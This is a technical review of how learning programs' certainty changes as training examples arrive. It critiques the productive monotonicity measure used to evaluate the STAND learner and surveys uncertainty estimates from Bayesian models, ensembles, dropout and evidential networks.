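Weitekamp and colleagues define productive monotonicity as the share of certainty changes on held-out steps that move toward 100% when the step is correct and toward −100% when it is incorrect. For held-out input *i*, let *q*ᵢ be the certainty the program gives to the true label before a new training example, and *q*′ᵢ the certainty it gives to that label afterwards. Then

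$$\text{productive monotonicity}=\frac{\text{number of inputs with } q'_i>q_i}{\text{number of inputs with } q'_i\neq q_i}$$

Inputs whose certainty stays the same are excluded. The size of a change doesn't matter, nor does whether it alters the predicted label. In the invented figures below, the second row shows the first row's change in reverse.

| | Seven inputs | Three inputs | Productive monotonicity | Average certainty in the true label | Accuracy |
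|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model gets worse | 90% → 93% | 70% → 40% | 70% | 84.0% → 77.1% | 100% → 70% |
| Model gets better | 93% → 90% | 40% → 70% | 30% | 77.1% → 84.0% | 70% → 100% |

In the first row, the model's certainty in the true label rises 3 points on seven inputs and falls 30 points on three. The score is fairly high, at 70%, even though the model now gets three more inputs wrong and its average certainty in the true label has fallen by 6.9 points.

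The measure also relies on the true labels, which a teacher doesn't have for new problems. A teacher sees only whether the model's certainty rose or fell, and a rise is a move away from the truth if the prediction is wrong. Suppose a model gets 90 held-out inputs right and 10 wrong. If its certainty rises on 65 of the right ones, falls on the other 25, and rises on all 10 wrong ones, productive monotonicity is 65%, even though the model became more certain of every error.

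### What would a good learner score?

A model can score well above 50% on productive monotonicity without learning anything, although Weitekamp and colleagues treat 50% as chance and anything above it as evidence of learning. Suppose a model keeps all its predicted labels and raises every certainty a little, as a boosted model may do when training runs longer. Each right prediction then moves toward the truth and each wrong one moves away, so productive monotonicity equals accuracy, and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 90%.

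The reverse case is worse. The over-confident model in the first section's table was right on 80% of inputs, with an average certainty of 96%. Lowering all its certainties would improve its calibration but give it a score of 20%.

A perfectly calibrated learner, meanwhile, can score close to 50%. Suppose it gives an input a probability *p* of being positive, and the next training example will move this up or down by δ with equal chances. Because the learner is calibrated, the input is positive with probability *p* + δ if the estimate goes up, and negative with probability 1 − *p* + δ if it goes down. The chance of a move toward the truth is therefore

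$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+\delta)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p+\delta)=\tfrac{1}{2}+\delta$$

If a typical change is 2 points, this ideal learner scores 52%. Its changes are small and evenly balanced, and a small change can't provide much information about any one input.

Calibrated learners whose moves are lopsided score very differently. Take a leaf with eight positive examples and no negatives, where Laplace's rule gives 90%. Another positive raises the estimate to 10/11, or 90.9%, and a negative lowers it to 9/11, or 81.8%. If Laplace's starting assumption holds, the next example in the leaf is positive nine times in ten. The expected score is then

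$$0.9\times\frac{10}{11}+0.1\times\frac{2}{11}\approx 84\%$$

Most of the changes here are small rises on positive inputs. If the measure left out changes below two points, as the 2026 version does, only the drops would count. The score would then fall to 18%, even though the learner is calibrated throughout, because the input is negative only 2 times in 11 after a drop.

A high or low score therefore doesn't show by itself how much to trust a learner's certainty. To interpret the score, one also needs the model's accuracy, the typical size of its changes, and whether certainty was generally rising or falling.

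### Arithmetic tutoring in 2024

For the 2024 tests, Weitekamp and colleagues replaced the human teacher with a program that gave ideal feedback. It marked every step the learner proposed and demonstrated any correct step that was missing. Each demonstration included the formula used to produce the step, so nearly all the remaining errors came from learning when a step applies, the part handled by STAND or the methods compared with it.

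The first task was adding pairs of three-digit numbers column by column, where the hard part is knowing when to carry a 1. The second was fraction arithmetic, which requires choosing whether to add, multiply, or convert before adding. Each learner trained on 100 random problems in 40 separate runs and was tested on 100 held-out problems after each training problem. The random forest had 100 trees, and no learner had a limit on tree depth.

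On both tasks, the forest and XGBoost scored about 50% for productive monotonicity. STAND scored considerably higher overall, although it stayed below 50% for the first 60 problems.

The dip matters because most of the learning happened during it. The table shows completeness, a strict form of accuracy that measures the share of situations in the held-out problems where the program proposes every correct next step and no incorrect ones. A perfect run is one that ended at 100% completeness.

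| | Addition, 20 problems | 50 problems | 100 problems | Perfect runs | Fractions, 20 problems | 50 problems | 100 problems | Perfect runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAND | 85.45% | 96.10% | 98.62% | 19 of 40 | 98.72% | 99.91% | 99.99% | 38 of 40 |
| Single tree | 75.75% | 91.86% | 96.97% | 10 of 40 | 88.15% | 97.24% | 99.88% | 38 of 40 |
| Random forest | 64.16% | 90.02% | 95.53% | 0 of 40 | 88.13% | 97.44% | 98.97% | 11 of 40 |
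| XGBoost | 81.20% | 95.40% | 98.01% | 3 of 40 | 81.12% | 96.20% | 97.34% | 27 of 40 |

Between the 20th and the 50th addition problem, STAND eliminated nearly three quarters of its remaining failures, even though more than half of its certainty changes were in the wrong direction. Its average certainty in the true label may still have risen if the changes in the right direction were larger, but we can't tell from the published measure.

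Weitekamp and colleagues suggest that STAND's space of rules was still growing during those problems, because addition needs rules with "or" in them. Fractions mostly need only simple "and" rules, so the space could shrink from the start. This fits the earlier example of the split leaf.

The full AI2T program also learns the order of steps, which makes the remaining rules simpler. With this feature, it reached 99.72% completeness on addition after 20 problems and 100% in all 40 runs by the end. The comparison of learners left out this feature, so the dip may be much shorter in the program that teachers use. A shorter dip would matter a great deal because the teachers in the user study trained the program on only 9 to 14 addition problems.

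### Old errors that come back

A second 2024 measure, which Weitekamp and colleagues call the error re-occurrence rate, is easier to interpret. It is the share of correct predictions that become wrong after the next training problem.

| | Addition | Fractions |
|---|---|---|
| STAND | 0.53% | 0.05% |
| Single tree | 0.38% | 0.06% |
| Random forest | 1.28% | 0.41% |
| XGBoost | 0.74% | 0.81% |

On addition problems, the forest lost about 13 of every 1,000 correct predictions at each update, more than twice as many as STAND. On fraction problems, XGBoost relapsed about 16 times as often as STAND. These relapses change the predicted label, so they would matter most to someone watching the program work.

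The single tree relapsed less than STAND on addition, even though it breaks ties at random at every refit. This doesn't fit well with the idea that random choices cause instability. One possible explanation is that the tree gets more predictions wrong, and the ones it got right may have been only the easier ones, which it was less likely to lose. Weitekamp and colleagues acknowledge that STAND didn't improve on single trees overall on addition.

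Each learner also chose its own next problem from a random pool. It rated each problem by its lowest certainty among the steps it predicted were correct, then picked the problem with the lowest rating. This helped find rare exceptions late in training but was less useful at the start, when almost any new example would help.

### Precision among the most certain ratings

XGBoost had the best results of the three on precision, the share of steps rated correct that really were correct.

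| Task and rating | STAND | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 90% or above | 93.19% | 97.15% | 98.35% |
| Addition, exactly 100% | 99.81% | 94.79% | 100% |
| Fractions, 90% or above | 95.70% | 95.19% | 99.39% |
| Fractions, exactly 100% | 100% | 93.72% | 100% |

The learner whose changes in certainty supposedly predicted changes in accuracy no better than chance also gave the most reliable high ratings. These results are compatible, since a calibrated learner that makes small, balanced adjustments would produce both.

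Weitekamp and colleagues call STAND's lower figure for ratings of 90% or above arguably desirable because it is closer to 90%. This reading is generous, because the group includes ratings of exactly 100%, which were almost always right. The group's other ratings must therefore have been right less often than the 93.19% for the whole group. If half the group were rated 100%, the other half would have been right only about 87% of the time, and STAND would be somewhat over-confident just below the top of its scale.

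The table doesn't show how often each learner gives a rating of 100%, which also matters. XGBoost's logistic function never quite reaches 100%, so its perfect score there must come from ratings that were rounded up. With its default settings, it would need about 200 examples in a leaf to come within half a percentage point of 100%. STAND can reach 100% much sooner, which is very useful to a teacher if those early ratings are right. Breaking precision down by the number of problems seen would show whether they are.

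### The 2026 tests

Weitekamp and colleagues describe the 2026 version of STAND as "highly accurate at estimating when its performance improves on holdout examples". They added neural networks and version spaces to the comparison and redefined productive monotonicity to exclude changes smaller than two percentage points.

By this stricter count, STAND scored between 60% and 70% after about ten examples, which means that three or four in every ten sizeable changes went the wrong way. Of the ratings it gave at 100% certainty, 99.71% were right. The description "highly accurate" fits the second figure much better than the first.

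Weitekamp and colleagues tested the learners on a game, on tutoring tasks and on the artificial task with 400 features, which was the hardest. On the artificial task, STAND finished with an accuracy of 92.8% and the forest with 56.2%. The training examples for that task were 80% positive, while the held-out inputs were about half positive.

Productive monotonicity favours more accurate learners, even if all of them grow more certain in exactly the same way, and STAND was usually the more accurate learner. Final accuracies on the artificial task show how large this effect can be. Suppose a model that was right on 92.8% of held-out inputs learned nothing more and merely raised each certainty by three points where possible. It would score about 93% for productive monotonicity, well above STAND's 60–70%. A forest with an accuracy of 56.2% would score only 56% by doing the same.

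### How much of the gap is refitting noise?

A random forest draws new random numbers whenever it retrains, and this alone moves its ratings up and down. Nobody has measured how much this randomness contributed to its scores of about 50%, but a rough calculation suggests it could explain most of the shortfall.

Suppose a run of 80 new examples raises a forest's vote for the true label of one input from 25% to 75%. Ten of the examples each add five percentage points, and the other 70 don't affect the vote. When the vote is near 50%, the difference in the vote between two refits has a standard deviation of about 7 points with 100 trees and about 1 point with 5,000 trees.

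| | All changes counted | Only changes above 2 points counted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trees | 53% | 54% |
| 5,000 trees | 56% | 88% |
| No refitting noise | 100% | 100% |

All three rows describe the same amount of learning. The learner without noise scores 100% because its rating doesn't change on the 70 irrelevant examples, so they aren't counted. The forest's rating changes on all of them, and half of those changes go the wrong way. The two-point filter was presumably meant to remove such noise, but it hardly helps a forest of 100 trees because most of the noise is larger than two points.

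Forests do become steadier with more trees. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), a paper on how disagreement disappears in large models, compared sets of ten separately grown forests on a simple regression problem, with between 1 and 64 trees in each forest. The ten forests disagreed less as the number of trees increased. But a forest of 5,000 trees takes about fifty times as long to train as one of 100, which was already slow enough to cause a noticeable delay in the tutoring program. STAND is free of this noise and takes almost no extra time to train, which is a real advantage even if it has nothing to do with version spaces.

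Neural networks, which Weitekamp and colleagues added in 2026, may be more affected by this. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) compared how much retrained networks' predictions vary because of random choices in training, such as the starting weights, and because of differences in the training sample. The random choices always had the larger effect, and the effect of resampling the data was 0.2 to 0.5 times as large on average. One of the datasets had 120,000 news articles, so the ratio may be quite different with thirty examples, where the sample varies much more.

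Noise explains the XGBoost result less easily, because XGBoost makes no random draws by default. Weitekamp and colleagues describe their XGBoost as using gradient-based sampling. If they switched that option on, its ratings would also have some refitting noise. If they didn't, the cause may be the starting probability, which recent versions estimate from the training labels. When a set of 20 positives and 5 negatives gains one more positive, the starting log-odds of every input rise by 0.05, which adds about 1.2 percentage points for an input at 50%. The trees partly cancel this shift, but the rest moves positive inputs toward the truth and negative ones away from it, which pulls the score toward 50% if the two are equally common.

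### Unequal training data

The 2026 artificial task made this last problem worse, because its training examples were 80% positive and its held-out inputs were not. Any learner that picks up the base rate (the share of positives) will raise its estimates for every input early in training. This shared rise scores 50% when half the held-out inputs are positive, but would have scored 80% if the held-out inputs had been 80% positive, like the training set.

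The mismatch affects accuracy too. A model that labelled every input positive would be right about half the time, and the forest's accuracy is only 56.2%. A forest would score roughly that if it classified all the positives correctly but only one negative in eight. On this task, the forest may have learned little beyond the base rate.

Weitekamp and colleagues had a good reason to use unequal training data, because they expect interactive teaching to produce many more positive examples than negative ones. They argue that methods that rely on how often a pattern appears will do badly on such data, and the forest's result supports this. But with unequal data, the test measures both learning a rule from few examples and ignoring a misleading base rate, and STAND could have won because of either ability.

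The second is partly fixable. If the training data have four positives per negative and new inputs have equal numbers of each, dividing the predicted odds by four corrects for the difference. A prediction of 80% becomes 50%, and one of 90% becomes 69%. This requires knowing the share of positives among new inputs, which a teacher may not know. The experimenter in a simulation does know it, and the corrected forest would have been a more informative comparison.

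### Tuning, recalibration and noisy labels

Another reason for caution is that Weitekamp and colleagues tuned STAND's shrinkage partly on productive monotonicity, which could have inflated the 60–70%. The usual safeguard is to choose settings on one group of tasks and report results on another. The tuning can't fully explain STAND's lead, though, because the 2024 version also scored higher than its rivals, and it had no such shrinkage and computed certainty by a different formula.

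None of the rivals had its percentages recalibrated, meaning adjusted afterwards to match observed frequencies. Recalibration could matter a great deal for precision at 90% or 100%, where the forest has the most to gain, but it matters less for productive monotonicity. If the same adjustment applies before and after each new example, and a higher rating always stays higher, then no change reverses direction. The score could then differ only if recalibration moved some changes across the two-point filter, for instance by stretching a one-point change into a three-point one. The score could also differ if the adjustment itself changed as data arrived.

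The most important gap concerns noisy data. On the six standard datasets, Weitekamp and colleagues reported only accuracy, so it is unknown whether STAND's certainty moves in the right direction on noisy data. It may not, because a wrong label makes STAND add branches, and each new leaf starts with its own long list of accidental features.

### Does keeping every good rule help?

Weitekamp and colleagues attribute STAND's advantage to its use of every tree that a greedy learner might have grown, whereas a forest bases its certainty on a random selection of trees. When a new example rules out some of STAND's trees, its certainty changes only because of that evidence.

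The argument is sound within its limits, and the accuracy results support part of it. After 20 fractions problems, STAND was more than ten points more accurate than the single tree, although the two methods grow trees in the same way and differ mainly in how many they keep.

Even with a complete version space, a new example can move the vote away from the truth. In the earlier example with three features, four rules remained after two training examples: "*a*", "*a* and *b*", "*a* and *c*", and "*a* and *b* and *c*". Suppose the true rule is "*a* and *c*", and the next training example is 101, which is positive. The two rules that require *b* drop out. The share of rules that are correct about 101 rises from half to all, but the share that are correct about 100, which is negative, falls from three of four to one of two. Mitchell's method is never unanimously wrong when its assumptions hold,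 but it scores 50% here because only one of the two changes is toward the truth. If the example after that is 110, which is negative, only the true rule is left, and the votes on 100 and 110 both move toward the truth.

STAND's specific set *S* may contribute as much as its coverage. Each added example in a leaf removes some coincidences from *S*, so most new inputs that reach the leaf match a larger share of what remains. Their certainty rises whether the prediction is right or wrong. Since most predictions are right, this general rise gives a score above 50%. In the dip during addition, splitting leaves had the opposite effect.

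A general rise of this sort still has some value. In noise-free tasks, accuracy improves as coincidences disappear, so a certainty that depends on them should rise with accuracy on average. It would fail when the examples are many but very similar, a case Weitekamp and colleagues themselves warn about. Repeating the test with one factor turned off at a time would show which one produces STAND's lead.

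### Other evidence on certainty as data grow

No other group appears to have repeated the comparison, and hardly anyone else has related changes in certainty to changes in accuracy at this scale. Some related studies track certainty as a training set grows, but most use more data or other kinds of model.

*Calibrated and uncertain* (2025) tested whether various models attach less uncertainty to their probabilities as they get more training points. For ordinary test inputs, uncertainty rose in evidential deep learning, a method that trains a network to output its own amount of evidence. In every other model it fell, as one would hope, or stayed constant. For inputs unlike the training data, all the other neural methods gave an uncertainty of about zero, whatever the size of the training set, so their certainty couldn't have tracked changes in accuracy.

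*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (November 2026) compared certainty with accuracy directly by training a text classifier on varying shares of a dataset labelled by a large language model. Average certainty was 4.8 points above accuracy with 5% of the data and 6.6 points above it with all of the data, so certainty rose by 1.8 points more than accuracy did. The calibration error did not change steadily in between. It was highest with 10% of the data, at 9.6%, and lowest with 20%, at 4.1%. These differences were about as large as those between runs with different random seeds, so a single run could easily have shown the opposite pattern.

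Researchers in active learning, where a program chooses which examples a person should label, have for years used changes in certainty to decide when to stop labelling. Their best-known rule, proposed by Andreas Vlachos in 2008, relies on a fall in average certainty on a large unlabelled set. It assumes that certainty rises until the informative examples run out and then drops. *Impact of Stop Sets on Stopping Active Learning for Text Classification* (Kurlandski and Bloodgood, 2022) compares this rule with one that ignores certainty and only checks whether successive models make the same predictions. On seven text datasets, agreement between successive models was the better guide to when to stop.

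*A Method for Stopping Active Learning Based on Stabilizing Predictions* (2014) points out that Vlachos's rule assumes the learner can't fully explain all the examples. In a noise-free task where some rule fits every example, the drop in certainty that marks the end of learning might never come. A fall in certainty would then mean something else, such as a newly discovered exception. So a fall can be a sign in one task that learning is over, and in another that it is still under way.

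Kurlandski and Bloodgood also found that it matters which inputs the average covers. Some earlier work had used the pool of examples not yet labelled. If the program always asks for labels on its least certain cases, the examples left in the pool get easier, so the average certainty can rise even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose the pool has 50 inputs with a certainty of 95% and another 50 with 60%, for an average of 77.5%. Labelling and removing 20 of the less certain ones raises the average to 81.9%.

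*Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime* (Kottke, Schellinger et al., 2019) tested whether existing methods could estimate a classifier's accuracy while it was still acquiring labels, without a separate test set. None of the methods tested was reliable, even on about the simplest data possible, two overlapping bell curves where the best classifier is right about 93% of the time. Kottke and colleagues note that a program that picks examples by its own uncertainty may never explore some regions, and can then seem very confident while performing poorly. They also cite Olivier Chapelle's observation that estimated probabilities are highly unstable when there are only a few labels. Chapelle's remedy was to add an imaginary example of each class, with a small weight, much as Laplace's rule does.

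### What a fairer test would measure

A better comparison would start from average certainty and accuracy themselves. Let *C*ₜ be a learner's average certainty on a large set of held-out inputs after *t* training examples, and *A*ₜ its accuracy on the same inputs. The natural measure is the correlation, across many runs, between the two changes over the next *k* examples:

$$\operatorname{corr}\left(C_{t+k}-C_t,\;A_{t+k}-A_t\right)$$

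Correlating the levels of certainty and accuracy would be too easy a test, because any two quantities that rise during training are correlated. Reporting the average change in log loss would also help, because it accounts for the size of each change in certainty and penalises rises in certainty on wrong predictions.

The held-out set has to be large because the changes in accuracy are small. If one new example alters 2% of the predictions, the change in accuracy has a standard error of up to 1.4 points with 100 held-out inputs and 0.14 points with 10,000. Generating extra inputs in a simulation takes almost no effort.

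Two controls would show how much of a learner's score has nothing to do with learning. One is to retrain on the same data with new random numbers and measure how far the ratings move. The other is to raise all of a finished model's certainties slightly and compute its productive monotonicity, which gives the score available for growing more certain without learning. In at least one version of the test, the forest should have several thousand trees or use random numbers that stay fixed for each example. The test should be run on held-out data with the same share of positives as the training data, and again with a different share, to show the effect of the base rate. It should also include noisy labels, and every learner's settings should be chosen on other tasks.

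A teacher trains one program, once, and wants to know whether it has learned the task, so the comparison that matters most to a teacher is between runs at the same stage. After 100 addition problems, 19 of STAND's 40 runs were perfect. If STAND's certainty can help a teacher recognize a program that has learned the task, it should have been visibly higher in those 19 runs than in the other 21. Weitekamp and colleagues could check this with their existing runs.

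## Do Bayesian models and ensembles grow surer at the right rate?

STAND treats all the trees it keeps as equally good. A Bayesian learner instead weights every model it considers by how well that model explains the training examples, then averages their predictions. If its starting assumptions are right, its average certainty equals its expected accuracy for any number of training examples. Neural networks can only approximate this average, and the approximations are least reliable when there are few examples.

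### Averaging over every model

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives each model *h* a probability before any data arrive. The training set *D* turns this into a posterior:

$$p(h\mid D)\;\propto\;p(h)\,p(D\mid h)$$

The last factor is the probability that the model gave to the training labels. The prediction for a new input *x* is the weighted average

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\sum_h p(y\mid x,h)\,p(h\mid D)$$

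In the earlier case with 80,601 rules, a rule that fits the training labels gives them a probability of 1, and any other rule gives them 0. If the prior gives every rule the same probability, the certainty of a prediction is the share of fitting rules that make it.

A Bayesian learner's certainty matches its accuracy if, across a large number of tasks, the true models occur at the rates given by its prior. Among the tasks that produce the same training set, the true models then occur at the rates given by the posterior. So if the learner gives an input an 80% chance of being positive, the input is positive in 80% of those tasks. This holds for training sets of any size.

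The guarantee holds on average over many tasks, though, and a teacher has only one. Laplace's rule, for example, estimates a single unknown rate by Bayesian averaging. If the true rate in the teacher's task is 50%, the rule's certainty after three examples averages 65%, but its accuracy is 50%.

### What a wrong prior does

The next table covers tasks whose true rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. It compares three learners, which are equally accurate because they all predict the more frequent label. The first has the right prior, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data. The second has a prior that favors rates close to 0% or 100%, which adds 0.1 of each. The third has a prior that favors rates close to 50%, which adds ten of each.

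| Training examples | Accuracy of all three | Certainty, right prior | Certainty, expecting extreme rates | Certainty, expecting rates near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 91.7% | 52.4% |
| 3 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 81.3% | 54.3% |
| 9 | 72.7% | 72.7% | 77.2% | 58.6% |
| 29 | 74.2% | 74.2% | 75.7% | 65.3% |
| 99 | 74.8% | 74.8% | 75.2% | 71.0% |

The learner that expects extreme rates becomes less certain as it becomes more accurate. So a wrong prior can make certainty move in the wrong direction, as well as make it too high or too low, even when the learner does all the averaging exactly. By 99 examples the data have mostly corrected this learner, but the one that expects rates near 50% is still almost four points too low. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) warns that the uncertainty in a prior can be artificially small when no observations support it.

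### A Gaussian process with one, two and five examples

A Gaussian process applies the same averaging to curves. Its prior says that the heights of the unknown curve at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, in which nearby heights are strongly correlated. A common choice for the correlation is

$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where ℓ sets how far the influence of an example reaches. If the observations have noise of variance σ², the remaining variance of the curve's height at a new input *x*\* is

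$$v(x_*)=k(x_*,x_*)-\mathbf{k}_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*$$

Here *K* contains the correlations between the training inputs, **k**\* contains those between the new input and each training input, and *I* is the identity matrix. The first term is the variance before any data, and the second is how much the training examples reduce it.

With ℓ = 1 and σ² = 0.1, one example at distance 1 leaves a variance of 1 − 0.368/1.1, or 0.67. The table shows the variance at four inputs as examples are added.

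| New input | One example, at 0 | Two examples, at 0 and 2 | Five examples, at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The second example reduces the uncertainty at input 1 because the two are next to each other, but the last three make almost no difference there. Input 10 remains nearly as uncertain as it was before any data. Suppose an input's class is positive wherever the curve is above zero. After one observation of +1 at input 0, the certainty of a positive class is 75% at input 1 and 50% at input 4.

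The variance formula doesn't include the training labels, so with fixed settings another example can never raise the variance. This is convenient for a teacher, but it also means a surprising label has no effect on the variance. The variance also depends heavily on the reach ℓ. Doubling ℓ to 2 cuts the variance at input 1 from 0.67 to 0.29 after the same single example, and one example isn't enough to determine which reach is right.

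Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, give a formula for how fast the variance falls in a Bayesian linear model with *d* uncorrelated features and *n* examples:

$$\text{epistemic variance}=\frac{d}{1/\sigma_0^2+n/\sigma^2}$$

where σ₀² is the prior variance of each weight. With ten features and both variances at 1, it gives 10 before any data, 0.91 after ten examples and 0.10 after a hundred. Once the examples outweigh the prior, doubling them halves the variance. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, note that this rate is standard for models whose weights the data can pin down. Neural networks aren't such models, because many different sets of weights give the same predictions.

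### Deep ensembles and dropout

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of five or ten copies of a network, each trained on the same data but with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. Its epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement between the copies, usually measured with the entropy formula described for forests.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, object that the disagreement within an ensemble reflects only the randomness of training, and not how the predictions would change with a different training sample. To measure both effects, they drew 20 training sets from a simulated task and trained ten networks on each. The predictions of these networks varied more than those of an ordinary ensemble of ten networks trained on one set. Training each member on a resample of that set, as a random forest does, still underestimated the variation.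 In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, the randomness of training had a larger effect than the choice of training sample. But the choice of sample should matter more with only ten examples, because replacing one changes a tenth of the data.

Dropout can estimate uncertainty with only one network. During training, the program switches off random units in the network at each step, which discourages memorising. If it keeps doing this at prediction time, 30 or 50 predictions for the same input will differ, and their spread serves as the uncertainty estimate.

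This spread depends on the dropout rate and the fitted weights. The number of examples affects it only by changing those weights. Suppose four units each add 1 to an input's log-odds. With a dropout rate of 50%, each contributes either 0 or 2, because programs double the output of the surviving units to keep the average the same. The log-odds then have a standard deviation of 2, whether the network learned those weights from ten examples or ten thousand.

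### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation also goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace but is separate from his rule for small counts. It involves training one network and measuring how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values. The posterior over the weights is then treated as a normal distribution centred on those values. The faster the fit worsens, the narrower the distribution.

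With few examples, the exact posterior can be very lopsided. The logistic regression from earlier has negatives at −2 and −1 and positives at 1 and 2. If its single weight has a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10, the best weight is 3.9, and the approximation is centered there with a standard deviation of 4.5. The approximation therefore assigns about 19% of the probability to negative weights, which misclassify all four examples. The exact posterior assigns them only 0.2%.

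For the new input at 0.5, the approximation is too cautious, giving a certainty of 76% when the exact average is 93%. A prior with a standard deviation of 1 lowers the approximate figure to 62%. The prior plays the same role as the earlier penalty on large weights, so averaging over weights doesn't remove the need to choose the prior well. Jiménez and colleagues add that in a large network, the method often covers only one of the many separate solutions that fit the data.

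### Evidential networks

With two classes, an evidential network outputs two numbers that work like counts of positive and negative examples. Counts of 9 and 1 mean a 90% probability based on little evidence, and counts of 90 and 10 mean the same 90% based on much more.

The training labels don't show how much evidence there is. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) analyses two ways of training such networks. The first scores only the averaged prediction. That prediction is the same for counts of 9 and 1 as for counts of 90 and 10, so the amount of evidence the network outputs is arbitrary.

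The second method scores each possible rate separately and averages the scores, so the network can lower its loss by outputting larger evidence counts. If 90% of the labels are positive, the average log loss is 0.383 for counts of 9 and 1, 0.330 for 90 and 10, and 0.325 in the limit of infinite counts. Infinite counts minimize the loss however few examples there are.

Developers therefore add a penalty for claiming too much evidence. Jürgens and colleagues showed that this penalty acts as an "uncertainty budget" whose total depends on the penalty's strength, not on the data. In a simulation with 100, 500 and 1,000 examples, they compared the networks' uncertainty with how much ordinary networks varied across 100 fresh training sets. The two differed substantially at every size, and changing the penalty's strength didn't fix the mismatch.

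Shen and Wornell (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, largely agree. They show that for many of these methods epistemic uncertainty doesn't vanish even with infinite data, and they regard such networks as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. Jürgens and colleagues accept that use, because detection only requires ranking inputs by uncertainty. Shen and Wornell also suggest adding uncertainty about the network's weights, which improves the estimates but takes more computation.

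### Does epistemic uncertainty fall as examples are added?

*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) found, encouragingly, that epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024), Fellaji and Pennerath looked at smaller training sets. They trained ensembles of ten image-recognition networks on varying amounts of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Epistemic uncertainty rose with more data up to about 1,000 images, then fell. With the smallest training sets, it was also about the same for right and wrong predictions, so it couldn't help find errors.

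They repeated the test with simpler networks of various sizes, using both ensembles and dropout. On handwritten digits, uncertainty fell with more data, as it should. On CIFAR-10, uncertainty was low for large networks trained on little data, where it should have been highest.

The follow-up by Fellaji and colleagues covered handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, starting from roughly 200 to 300 images. Each larger training set included the previous one. The table shows how often moving to the next larger set lowered the average epistemic uncertainty.

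| Method | Handwritten digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 100% | 92% | 77% |
| Evidential network | 92% | 88% | 92% |
| Deep ensemble | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| Conflictual ensemble | 100% | 97% | 98% |

The evidential networks' uncertainty usually moved in the right direction, although its level means little. In *Calibrated and uncertain* it moved the wrong way, so the direction isn't dependable across set-ups either.

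Fellaji and colleagues propose the conflictual ensemble as a remedy. Each member trains with a slight bias toward a different class, equivalent to adding one fake example of that class for every 20 real ones. The members therefore disagree when data are scarce and agree more as real examples are added. Uncertainty fell more regularly than in an ordinary ensemble, and calibration improved on two of the three datasets. But the ordinary ensemble was better at separating right predictions from wrong ones on all three, by margins ranging from slight to clear.

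The number of fake examples also grows with the number of real ones, so the bias never disappears. Even with unlimited, perfectly labelled data in ten classes, ensemble members that fit this training goal exactly would keep about 4% of the maximum epistemic uncertainty.

Fellaji and colleagues blame the failures of the other methods on poor approximation. They proved that with an exact posterior, epistemic uncertainty falls on average as examples arrive. But the proof averages over examples drawn from the model's own predictions, so a wrong prior can also make uncertainty rise. Suppose a learner considers only two models, with positive rates of 20% and 80%. The second is true, but the learner gives it a prior probability of 5%. Two positive examples raise that probability to 46%, and epistemic uncertainty rises from 0.06 to 0.28 bits. Three more positives bring it down to 0.02. The initial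 rise is appropriate because the learner is moving probability from the false model to the true one.

### Was the hole partly a result of too little training?

Fellaji and Pennerath trained their simpler networks for a fixed number of passes through the data, so networks trained on fewer images also received fewer updates. At 128 images per update, 100 passes over 50,000 images give about 39,100 updates, while 100 passes over 500 images give only 400. A network that has barely started to learn may give similar, vague predictions whatever its starting weights, so the members of an ensemble of such networks may disagree little.

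de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, avoided this by increasing the number of passes as they reduced the data. They trained on seven amounts, from 1% to 100%, and correlated epistemic uncertainty with the error rate across them. A value near 1 means that the two fell together.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Clothing images | Wine | Brain signals |
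|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.958 | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.976 |
| Dropout | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.728 | 0.787 |
| DropConnect | 0.917 | 0.939 | 0.677 | −0.893 |
| Flipout | 0.899 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.879 |

DropConnect switches off individual weights instead of whole units, and Flipout learns a normal distribution for each weight in part of the network. The wine dataset, with only about 140 training examples at full size, is the closest to a teacher's situation. Ensembles did well on it, although the results varied much more between runs than on the image datasets.

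These results make undertraining a plausible cause of the hole, but they don't prove it. Only one of the seven CIFAR-10 training sets had fewer than 1,000 images, and a correlation over the whole range can stay high even if uncertainty changes in the wrong direction among the smallest sets. The result also depends on the formula for epistemic uncertainty. For dropout on the wine data, the entropy formula gave a correlation of 0.728, while another common formula gave −0.746.

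De Jong and colleagues also found that the estimated label noise usually rose with more data, although the actual noise hadn't changed. When a network fits all of a small set of examples, no training errors are left to indicate noise, and its predictions are confident. The noise part of the ensemble's total uncertainty is therefore too low when the epistemic part is highest.

### The smallest samples

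In *Exploring the Limits of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Low-Shot Settings*, Valdenegro-Toro (2021) tested ensembles, dropout and several other methods on CIFAR-10 and clothing images. The training sets ranged from one example per class, or ten images in all, to 5,000 per class. Every method became more certain with more data, as it should. But with small training sets, most methods were well calibrated on the images they had trained on and poorly calibrated on new ones.

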